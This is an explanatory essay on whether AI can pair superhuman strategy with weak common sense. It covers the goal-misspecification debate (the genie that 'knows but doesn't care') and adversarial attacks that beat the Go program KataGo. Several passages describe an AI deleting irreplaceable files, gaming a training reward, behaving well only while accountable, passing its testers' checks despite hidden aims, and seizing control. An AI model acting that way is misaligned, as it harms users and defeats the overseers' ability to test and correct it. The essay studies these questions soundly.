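# Can AI Systems Combine Superhuman Strategic Ability with Weak Common Sense?

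## What do strategic ability, common sense and understanding mean here?

The best artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at some tasks that take people years to master, but struggle with others that a child finds easy. Researchers call this unevenness relative to human abilities "jaggedness".

AI's failures of common sense contrast most sharply with its results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it yet. A year earlier, AI from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.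 Metz recounts in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that a few months after the Olympiad, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. When he asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

The mathematical systems and the chatbots may not have been the same models, and Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared. The contrast also matches the worry about brilliant strategists with no common sense less closely than it seems to, because proving a theorem is not really strategy.

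### Three abilities

Strategic ability is skill at choosing a series of actions that reaches a goal when opponents or circumstances respond to each action. Chess requires it because a move that looks good is worthless if the opponent has a good reply. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) mentions a 1989 computation of pi to more than a billion decimal places. That computation took far more steps than a game of chess, but it didn't require strategic ability because nothing responded to those steps. The same is arguably true of the Navier–Stokes proof, since a failed approach teaches the prover something but doesn't change the problem.

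Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes, together with the habit of applying it without being told to. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of his 1984 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If he spilled the glass of water on his podium, everyone in the room would know that the glass would break and that the water would not splash even ten feet. He pointed out that nobody works this out using the Navier–Stokes equations. Most people don't know them, and no one could solve them in time to get out of the way. In 2026, an AI system apparently settled a famous question about those equations, but that doesn't show whether it would think to move a glass back from the edge of a table.

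Misreading a clock is a weakness of perception rather than of common sense. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index 2026 cites a leading model that solves graduate-level physics questions but reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Reading a dial means finding the hands, telling them apart and estimating two angles, so a model can fail at it and still understand what it means to miss a train.

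The "habit" part of the definition matters as much as the knowledge. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, an essay on the computer scientist Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a coffee mug. Its owner could list endless facts about it, such as that it breaks if dropped from a window or that it weighs less than Saturn. But when a draught blows in, the only fact that matters is that the mug will hold down the papers. On this view, common sense is mostly seeing which fact is relevant at the moment.

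Conceptual understanding is a grasp of an idea that carries over to unfamiliar cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes one model that showed such understanding and another that lacked it. In the first experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text), a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid world written out as text. It then handled direction words that were not in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the world. The other model learned from taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

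There is no generally agreed definition of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports a recent framework that separates ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough, from model-based accounts, on which it also needs a satisfactory internal picture of the world. Carry-over to new cases is a fairly strict ability-based standard. The taxi model shows why it has to be strict, because its behaviour on ordinary routes showed almost no sign of its faults.

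### Closed and open worlds

A closed world, such as chess or Go, has fixed and known rules and possible moves. In an open world, such as a kitchen or an airport terminal, anything may turn out to matter. The New Atlantis quotes Larson's complaint that Manhattan is not a "scaled-up version" of Go. Mathematics is close to a closed world because its rules are precise and its answers are right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* partly attributes models' rapid improvement at mathematics to these features.

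(Computer scientists also speak of the "closed-world assumption", which is something else: a convention by which a database treats whatever it does not state as false. If it contains no statement that camels fly, then camels don't fly.)

Open worlds are full of implicit constraints, conditions that a request does not state but that any sensible answer must meet. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy imagines hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, although nobody mentioned a top. If the builder includes one and the customer objects that the bird is a penguin and doesn't need a top, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said so. Chess has no such implicit constraints, because its rules list everything that counts.

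Strategy is possible in both kinds of world, but in an open one it overlaps with common sense. McCarthy noted that a program competing with people must be able to represent what they know, want and intend.

### McCarthy, MYCIN and Moravec

People have complained that machines do hard things and miss easy ones for about as long as AI has existed. McCarthy's 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense* observed that programs were beginning to solve problems that demand high intelligence in humans, while nobody had yet programmed some of the simplest verbal reasoning. It proposed an "advice taker", a program that would accept plain statements of fact in a formal language and draw the obvious conclusions. In the published *Discussion of the Paper*, the machine-translation pioneer Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy's paper defines a program as having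 common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it is told and what it already knows. A program that draws the right conclusion only when someone prompts it would not qualify, because the deduction has to be automatic.

By 1984 McCarthy had a real example in MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. When physicians used it as its designers intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and about as well as specialists. But its variables could stand only for such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments. It could not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It collected facts about a patient but could not compare two patients. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended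 two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then.

McCarthy judged MYCIN's lack of common sense less harshly than people tend to remember. The physician using it was there to supply the common sense, and McCarthy told a questioner that programs' need for it is "not a truism", since MYCIN and the chess programs of the day did useful work without any. MYCIN also lacked strategic ability, because its rules went straight from findings to treatment without forecasting what the treatment would do. It therefore shows expertise without common sense, which is weaker than strategy without common sense.

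Moravec turned such observations into a general claim, now called Moravec's paradox, that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. When researchers in the early 1970s connected their reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms, the programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and everyday knowledge. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, while humans have had perhaps a hundred thousand to practise abstract thought, so the skills that feel effortless rely on the most machinery in the brain.

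The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is mostly wrong. His article *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, points out that no one has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers ignore the many that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out is enough to produce a negative correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. The paradox also didn't predict much. Computer vision was a standard example of a "hard" problem until about 2012, when it abruptly got much easier. Narayanan instead distinguishes closed domains, where machines reason well, from open ones, where reasoning is hard because it needs common sense.

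His objection works against the paradox as a law. It is much weaker against jaggedness, which requires only that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI and others are the reverse, not a correlation across all tasks. Both kinds clearly exist, although people disagree about which tasks belong to them. In November 2026, after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with help from the AI model Claude, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that machines still cannot drive everywhere unaided, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports the reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers.

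### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under given conditions. A child may fail a test because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may fail because it cannot produce an answer in the required format, even though, as van Duijn and colleagues note, it may assign the right answer a higher probability than the others. Comparisons with people are also often uneven, because human volunteers get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

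Keeping the two apart guards against anthropomorphism, which here means inferring human abilities from a success. Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child can track what someone else believes. In these tests, a character puts an object away, someone moves it while he is out, and the child says where the character will look for it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, matched people on published tests of this kind, but those tests were probably in its training text. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on social-reasoning tests written for the study.

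The opposite mistake is to deny an ability because of one failure. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this anthropodenial in the case of animals, and some philosophers now call it anthropocentric bias in the case of machines. Keller and Eisenmann blame the habit of treating mental abilities as all-or-nothing. For instance, some critics saw models fail on larger versions of logic puzzles and concluded that the models do not think at all, though most people would fail those versions too.

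The distinction between competence and performance can be misused. If every blunder is dismissed as a performance error, "competence" no longer means anything. A claim that a system has an ability it failed to show needs positive evidence, such as the same system succeeding when someone rewords the question. Even if the system has the ability, its blunder still affects the people who have to deal with the consequences.

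### Four things "lacks common sense" can mean

People who say an AI system lacks common sense have usually seen it do something silly and are guessing at the cause, and there are at least four possible causes.

The knowledge may be absent. This was MYCIN's condition with respect to death.

In other cases, a system may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The chatbots that recommended walking presumably contained the information that a mechanic needs the car. Language models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it. As some evidence for this explanation, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3-8B, separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model can represent the truth early in processing and still give a wrong answer. That is plausible, but a model doesn't always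 use the information that researchers can extract from it.

A system may also misread the situation. In one false-belief test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the label still fooled the person. Many of these errors went away when other researchers stated that the person could see the popcorn. The model could keep track of beliefs, but it had failed to infer what the person could see.

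Finally, the system may understand the situation well enough but pursue a different goal from the one an observer expects. Researchers gave GPT-4 a scenario in which a burglar asks where the valuables are, and it consistently suggested pointing him to the wrong room. Someone who heard only the answer might conclude that GPT-4 had lost track of where the valuables were.

A single act can involve all of these. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, and its harness is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a computer's owner tells an agent to "clear the old files off this computer", and it deletes everything that nobody has opened for five years, including the only copies of the family photographs. The request had an implicit constraint, to keep what cannot be replaced, and most human helpers would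 have respected it without being told.

| Cause | Why the photographs are gone | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absent | Nothing in the model connects old photographs with things people cannot replace | It answers wrongly when someone asks whether the owner would mind |
| Knowledge not applied | The model turned "old" into a date filter and never brought to bear what it knows about photographs | It answers that question correctly, and a reminder before the task changes what it does |
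| Situation misread | The model took the folder for a duplicate of a backup that does not exist | Once it has the facts about the backup, it spares the photographs without any reminder |
| Something else pursued | The model expected the owner to mind, but its training had rewarded freed disk space | Reminders and correct facts make no difference, but a change in what training rewards does |

The deletion is the same in every row, so it can't show on its own which row applies. Absent knowledge is a gap in competence, while unapplied knowledge is a failure of performance. Even a person with excellent common sense can misread a situation, for example by throwing out the wrong envelope. Pursuing something else is the unusual case, because the system may fully understand photographs and people, and greater strategic ability would only make it more dangerous. It is also the hardest to establish,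 since a system with its own aims and a good understanding of its testers could pass every check in the right-hand column. Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. For example, an agent might half-assume that a backup exists and never look, a misreading that applying a little common sense would have prevented.

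## Is a brilliant strategist that misunderstands ordinary things a contradiction?

An agent doesn't have to be very capable to delete someone's family photographs, so that sort of blunder isn't paradoxical. But some of the best-known stories about dangerous AI combine a similar blunder with enormous power. In one, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) tries to make humanity happy by rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. A common objection is that a machine able to do this to everyone would surely know that nobody wanted it.

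Written out, the objection is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To overpower humanity, a system needs an accurate model of the world and of people.
2. An accurate model of people includes what they mean by their requests.
3. A system that knows what people mean by a request won't act on an elementary misunderstanding of it.
4. Therefore, a system strong enough to overpower humanity won't act on elementary misunderstandings of what people ask.

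People who make this argument usually conclude that disasters like the one with the jars can't happen. They rarely state the further assumption this requires, that a system that knows what people want will also do it. Most of the debate since 2006 has been about this assumption, and much less has been about the first premise, although the argument fails without it.

### Smiley faces, jars and dopamine

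In a 2001 article, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a reward. The machines would recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, objected that a neural network trained on examples to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley as a smile. A superintelligence that used this network to measure its success might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys.

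In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. In earlier feedback on Yudkowsky's draft, Hibbard had predicted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also make it better than any human at recognizing faces and voices. Yudkowsky quoted this feedback in *Magical Categories* and called it indignant, but was not persuaded.

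Hibbard was right that a good recogniser could tell the two kinds of face apart, but its training could still lead it to reward both. A machine might do this even if it never mistook a photograph of a smile for a living one. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a similar later answer from Yudkowsky, that even a million training examples may not rule out the tiny faces if none of the examples includes one. A system that somehow excluded every fake would not be confused about faces, but Yudkowsky added that it would fill the galaxy with real smiling faces, as many as the available matter allowed.

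Loosemore sides with Hibbard, and in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of his paper posted on a forum, he suggests that most laypeople would too. His title comes from a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He sees a "glaring inconsistency" in an AI that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. If a person seriously proposed the jars as the best route to universal happiness, he writes, most of us would question their sanity. Most of us would, but the comparison works only if the AI believes that benevolence calls for jars. An AI with no interest in benevolence could make the same plan without holding any silly beliefs.

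The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because he thinks they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements, yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In his view, the ability to work out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install it.

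Two other claims in the same essay make this hard to maintain. Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If so, a machine can work out what a speaker wants without being inclined to do it. He also describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of its own domain. A machine could then have an excellent gadget for chemistry and a poor one for conversation without contradiction. Pinker could reply that he is attacking stories about an all-knowing AI, and the charge of contradiction is fair against those stories.

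Pinker also doubts that people gifted enough to build such an AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He supports this prediction about people with the safety record of advanced societies, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. He credits the fall to governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics, a method that cannot work for an accident that kills everyone.

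### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Yudkowsky and his allies reply that the AI in these stories does understand the request. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, summarized this reply in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett takes the title to describe an AI that pursues the exact goal its programmers gave it but doesn't care what they meant, though the title can also suggest an AI that disobeys.

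The programmers have to supply the goal at the start, when they understand their own values imperfectly and the system may not understand them at all. In a passage Barnett quotes, Bensinger writes that this imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis" of the system's actions long after the system has become clever enough to see the mistake. Telling the early system to adopt better values once it can understand them doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to write that instruction too and can get it wrong.

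Bensinger can therefore accept all four lines of the argument. He can agree that a very strong system would have an accurate model of people, including what they mean, and would not misunderstand the request. But he rejects the unstated step from knowing what people want to doing it. The people still end up in the jars, even though the AI knows they would have hated the idea.

As with the deleted photographs, a protest would correct a system that had misunderstood the goal but not one that didn't share it. Experience won't correct a difference in goals either. A system with false beliefs about how people behave has a reason to revise them, because its plans will tend to fail. But if its goal differs from what its makers wanted, its plans may work very well and give it no such reason to change the goal.

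Writing down a goal that matches what you intend is harder than it sounds. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept English, so he gives it a photograph of her and specifies that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, but it is set to make any future in which he presses the button extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

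In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so with an explosion that kills her. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He doesn't think to tell the machine to keep her alive because a human rescuer would do so without being told. John McCarthy's bird cage example involves the same kind of implicit constraint, since a builder should know that the cage needs a top even if the customer doesn't mention it. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because there are far too many of these constraints to list.

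### Should a fallible machine doubt its own goal?

Loosemore thinks that a machine which knows and doesn't care would contain a contradiction of its own. Any intelligent system would know that it can be wrong, because its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. Yet in the disaster scenarios the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He imagines the programmers reminding the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example, and that they are therefore objecting to the dopamine plan. He argues that the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care".

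Loosemore regards that answer as absurd, but it is central to Bensinger's argument. A machine that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to doubt its beliefs, including those about what the programmers meant, but no similar reason to doubt its goal, because a goal isn't a belief and can't be false. A chess program can be unsure which move is best, but no evidence will make it try to lose, even evidence that people want it to. People are similar. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn what sex evolved for do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

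Loosemore would be right about a machine whose goal was to do whatever its designers meant by a certain sentence. What they meant is a matter of fact that the machine could get wrong, so its uncertainty would lead it to heed their objections. It is unclear whether designers can give a machine such a goal.

In passages that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky agrees that code for checking with the programmers would be "an extremely good idea", but he fears that a machine with the goal of maximising their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. Loosemore has a point, because a rule to ask first is different from an instruction to maximise approval. But the designers would still have to make the machine follow the rule when breaking it would be more effective.

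Loosemore's view of how people would build advanced AI has held up well. He blamed the scenarios on a design he called Canonical Logical AI, which stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates which plan serves them best. He noted that nobody had ever built a general intelligence that way, whereas about seven billion human minds already worked by balancing many weak constraints at once. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to those minds than to Canonical Logical AI, and nobody typed in their values (if they have any) as explicit statements. But human minds are poor evidence that such systems do what others intend, since con artists understand their victims' wishes very well and cheat them anyway.

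### Would it see that its goal was wrong?

A more ambitious version of the charge concerns ethics rather than requests. In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers virtually every domain people care about. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. Ethics is one of the domains people care about, so on their argument a machine with superhuman general intelligence would reason about ethics better than we do. It would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would drop the goal.

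The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could reflect on its goal. But it needs a criterion to decide whether another goal is better, and while it is deliberating, its only criterion is the number of paperclips. Switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems would not usually produce more paperclips, so the machine keeps its original goal.

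Häggström does describe a case in which the machine would switch goals. A stronger AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it can find, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine accepts for the sake of the paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes the goal stable by definition. It leaves open whether anyone will build a machine with a goal that fixed, and Loosemore expects that the machine would redesign itself first.

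Müller and Cannon also object that such a machine apparently can think "I can't win at Go if I'm turned off" but can't think "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that it can consider both thoughts, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, which it is too intelligent to believe. If its only goal is to win at Go and "negative utility" means fewer wins, then killing everyone has negative utility only if it reduces the number of wins. He admits that this argument assumes there is no objective badness that would motivate the machine whatever its goals, and he leaves that question partly open.

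Understanding an ordinary request doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. What somebody meant by "make us happy" is a fact about that person, so a superintelligence could know it, though it might not act on that knowledge.

### What testing would catch

Kaj Sotala had argued for MIRI's position, but long discussions in a Facebook group convinced him that Loosemore had a point. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), he asks readers to imagine an AI in training. Its programmers tell it to put a red block on a green one, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet, and the tasks gradually become more ambiguous. For each task, the AI must use context to work out what the programmers want. He argues that an AI that responded to "make people happy" with dopamine drips would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed much earlier in training, perhaps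 by writing a sonnet when told to move a block.

Sotala concludes that many of the standard thought experiments are misleading, though still useful for laypeople who suppose that a simple rule, such as making people happy, would keep an AI safe. He distinguishes two claims. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, because it doesn't care about some of the things people care about. He thinks most people would accept this, since humans routinely destroy animals' habitats without hating the animals. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is so hard that even careful designers may fail. Stories about literal-minded machines illustrate the first claim, but he thinks they don't support the second.

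He defends only the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up with different values. He gave up the stronger version partly because learning algorithms had turned out to pick up complicated concepts as a side effect of learning simple tasks. For example, a system that learned only to judge whether English sentences were valid also built an internal representation of many regularities of the world.

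Sotala suggests that values might be harder for an AI than other concepts partly because people have information that an AI lacks, such as what it feels like to share someone's pain. Another possible reason is that values depend on needs. An AI doesn't eat, so it might come to value cows' lives as highly as human ones much sooner than meat-eaters would.

His most troubling suggestion is that many people behave decently only because others would punish them if they didn't. An AI might similarly learn that certain actions, including certain answers to questions about its values, benefit it while people can hold it accountable. Those actions would stop benefiting it once it had enough power.

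Testing catches misunderstanding well because a system that misunderstands what its testers want can't reliably fake the answers they are looking for. Better common sense would therefore remove the failures that are easiest to notice and leave those caused by a difference in goals.

### What have language models shown?

For most of this debate, no machine could reliably follow ordinary requests, so both sides had to imagine one. By 2023 Barnett could point to GPT-4. His claim is about producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form that people can consult and use. This task lies between understanding human values and caring about them. He asks readers not to take his article as saying that Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

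MIRI's researchers often presented this task as hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to solving the problem. Its judgments of whether an outcome is good or bad are about as reasonable as an ordinary person's, and it generally does what people meant, even if that isn't quite what they said.

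In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting to people citing the essay as proof that he or MIRI once expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He points out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. The essay is about how complex human values are, which matters for what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

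On this narrow point the story supports him, because the pump understands nothing and so can't misread anyone. But the essay also discusses genies of differing intelligence, and one reviewer of Barnett's article found it implausible that the essay wasn't a parable about AI. In any case, the note rebuts a claim Barnett had already disowned and doesn't address his point that people can now consult a fairly good judge of outcomes.

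In 2010 somebody remarked that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If that had been right, machines would have learned to understand requests only shortly before they could take over the world, too late for their makers to use that understanding to design safe goals. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. AI learned to understand language well years before any model could overpower humanity. That makes a catastrophe caused by a simple misunderstanding less likely than the old stories suggest, although the chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop show that their understanding still has gaps.

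It is much less clear whether GPT-4's good behaviour shows that it cares about human values. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had already warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so both sides would predict good behaviour from a weak system. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, he restated his case, arguing that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend them, contrary to the old picture of an AI that rigidly pursues a flawed goal. That describes chatbots fairly, but some agents that work for hours with tools have since gone against their users' evident intentions.

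### Possible, but how likely?

There is no contradiction in a system that defeats every opponent and understands very little. The Outcome Pump, a hypothetical device, has no model of people, yet it gets whatever its owner specifies, whatever stands in the way, by resetting time until that outcome occurs. A real machine can't try out every future and discard the failures, so it needs a model to predict what will happen.

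How much a strategist's model of the world must contain is an empirical question. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without any such model, but it had no strategy either. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, sees no clear argument that a system would need common sense to take over the world. He cites a program with superhuman skill at Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes through a maze. The program apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner stays there forever, which every human player quickly notices. Sokoban is a closed world with no opponents, so the example is weak evidence about taking over a world where people would fight back.

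Häggström also suspects that "common sense" is just a label for whatever people still do better than AI. An AI camera operator once followed a linesman's bald head instead of the football. In his view, a human who takes this as proof that AI lacks common sense has no better case than an AI that concludes humans lack it because they are worse at chess. This argument is weaker once common sense has a fixed definition. He is more persuasive in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (2022), the published version, where he rejects the assumption that AI must match people in every ability before it could seize control, since it would need only the abilities required to do so.

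The second premise is also doubtful, because a model of people can be good enough to win with and still be wrong about them. Sotala once spoke with someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who had believed, until a rather late age, that people who cried when they were hurt were using a deliberate strategy to get sympathy. This person discovered that the pain was real only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. Before that, they had been socially successful, even charismatic, by treating social life as a complicated game between manipulators. This is one person's account of themselves, but it is plausible.

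How far an AI could get with such a mistaken model probably depends on its methods. Häggström notes that people exert much of their control over the world through language. An AI that took over mainly by persuading people would almost certainly have to understand what they mean. One that mistook crying for a negotiating tactic might still get a long way if it relied on breaking into computers.

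## Do superhuman game-playing programs understand the games they win?

It is easier to test whether a successful player has badly wrong ideas in board games than in social life, because researchers can play the same program thousands of times and the rules decide who was right about a position. Someone can apparently get through years of social life with a badly wrong idea of why people cry, but nobody can rerun that person's life to check. The best Go and chess programs are far stronger than any human, yet in both games people have found positions that these programs badly misjudge and that human players read correctly.

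### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, a free Go program, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. It uses the network's estimates of later positions to revise the value of the first move. Go programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays.

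KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts its network so that its move probabilities better match those produced by the search and its predictions of the winner better match the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples to learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned in the same way. The method needs no human games, but the network learns mostly about the kinds of position that arise in self-play.

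### A weak player that beats a strong one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to exploit an opponent's weaknesses rather than to play well in general. The researchers didn't use the inner workings of KataGo's network, but they could query it for its move in any position. Their program started with a random network and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it wouldn't simply imitate its opponent. Because a random player would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, the researchers started it against an early, weak version. They moved on to stronger versions as it began to win, then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

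The first weakness the attacker found in KataGo was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo trained with, an area counts as a player's territory only if it contains no enemy stones. The attacker secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones over the rest of the board and waited for KataGo to pass. Human players would normally agree to remove the hopeless stones. Still, KataGo had trained under these rules, and its network badly misjudged the result. After KataGo's last move, the network predicted a win by about 135 points, with a probability above 99.5%, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The attacker's own network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so the error isn't inherent to neural networks.

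The trick worked mainly against KataGo without search, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about when to pass. They then trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won by capturing one large ring of KataGo's stones. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 visits a move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human, but at 4,096 visits it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

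The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. When they put it on a public server, it played over 2,300 games and ended up with roughly a beginner's rank. Almost anyone who plays Go seriously can beat the attacker, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. If it won by being a stronger player, it would have beaten the humans too.

The attacker also won a few games against programs it had never played before: 8 of 132 against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, though the best humans almost never beat either program. People were better at applying the trick to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo-based program on the same public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones,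 an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

### The ring, step by step

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, where they stay unless captured. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A surrounded group that cannot make two such points is effectively lost, so players usually leave it and play elsewhere.

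Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo had the black stones and 1,600 visits a move.

1. White, the attacker, plays badly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chances is above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be well ahead.
2. At move 20, White begins to build a small, square clump of stones that by any normal judgment is dead.
3. From move 74, White starts to surround the black stones around the clump. Over the next hundred moves or so, those black stones link up into a closed ring, with White's clump inside it and more white stones outside.
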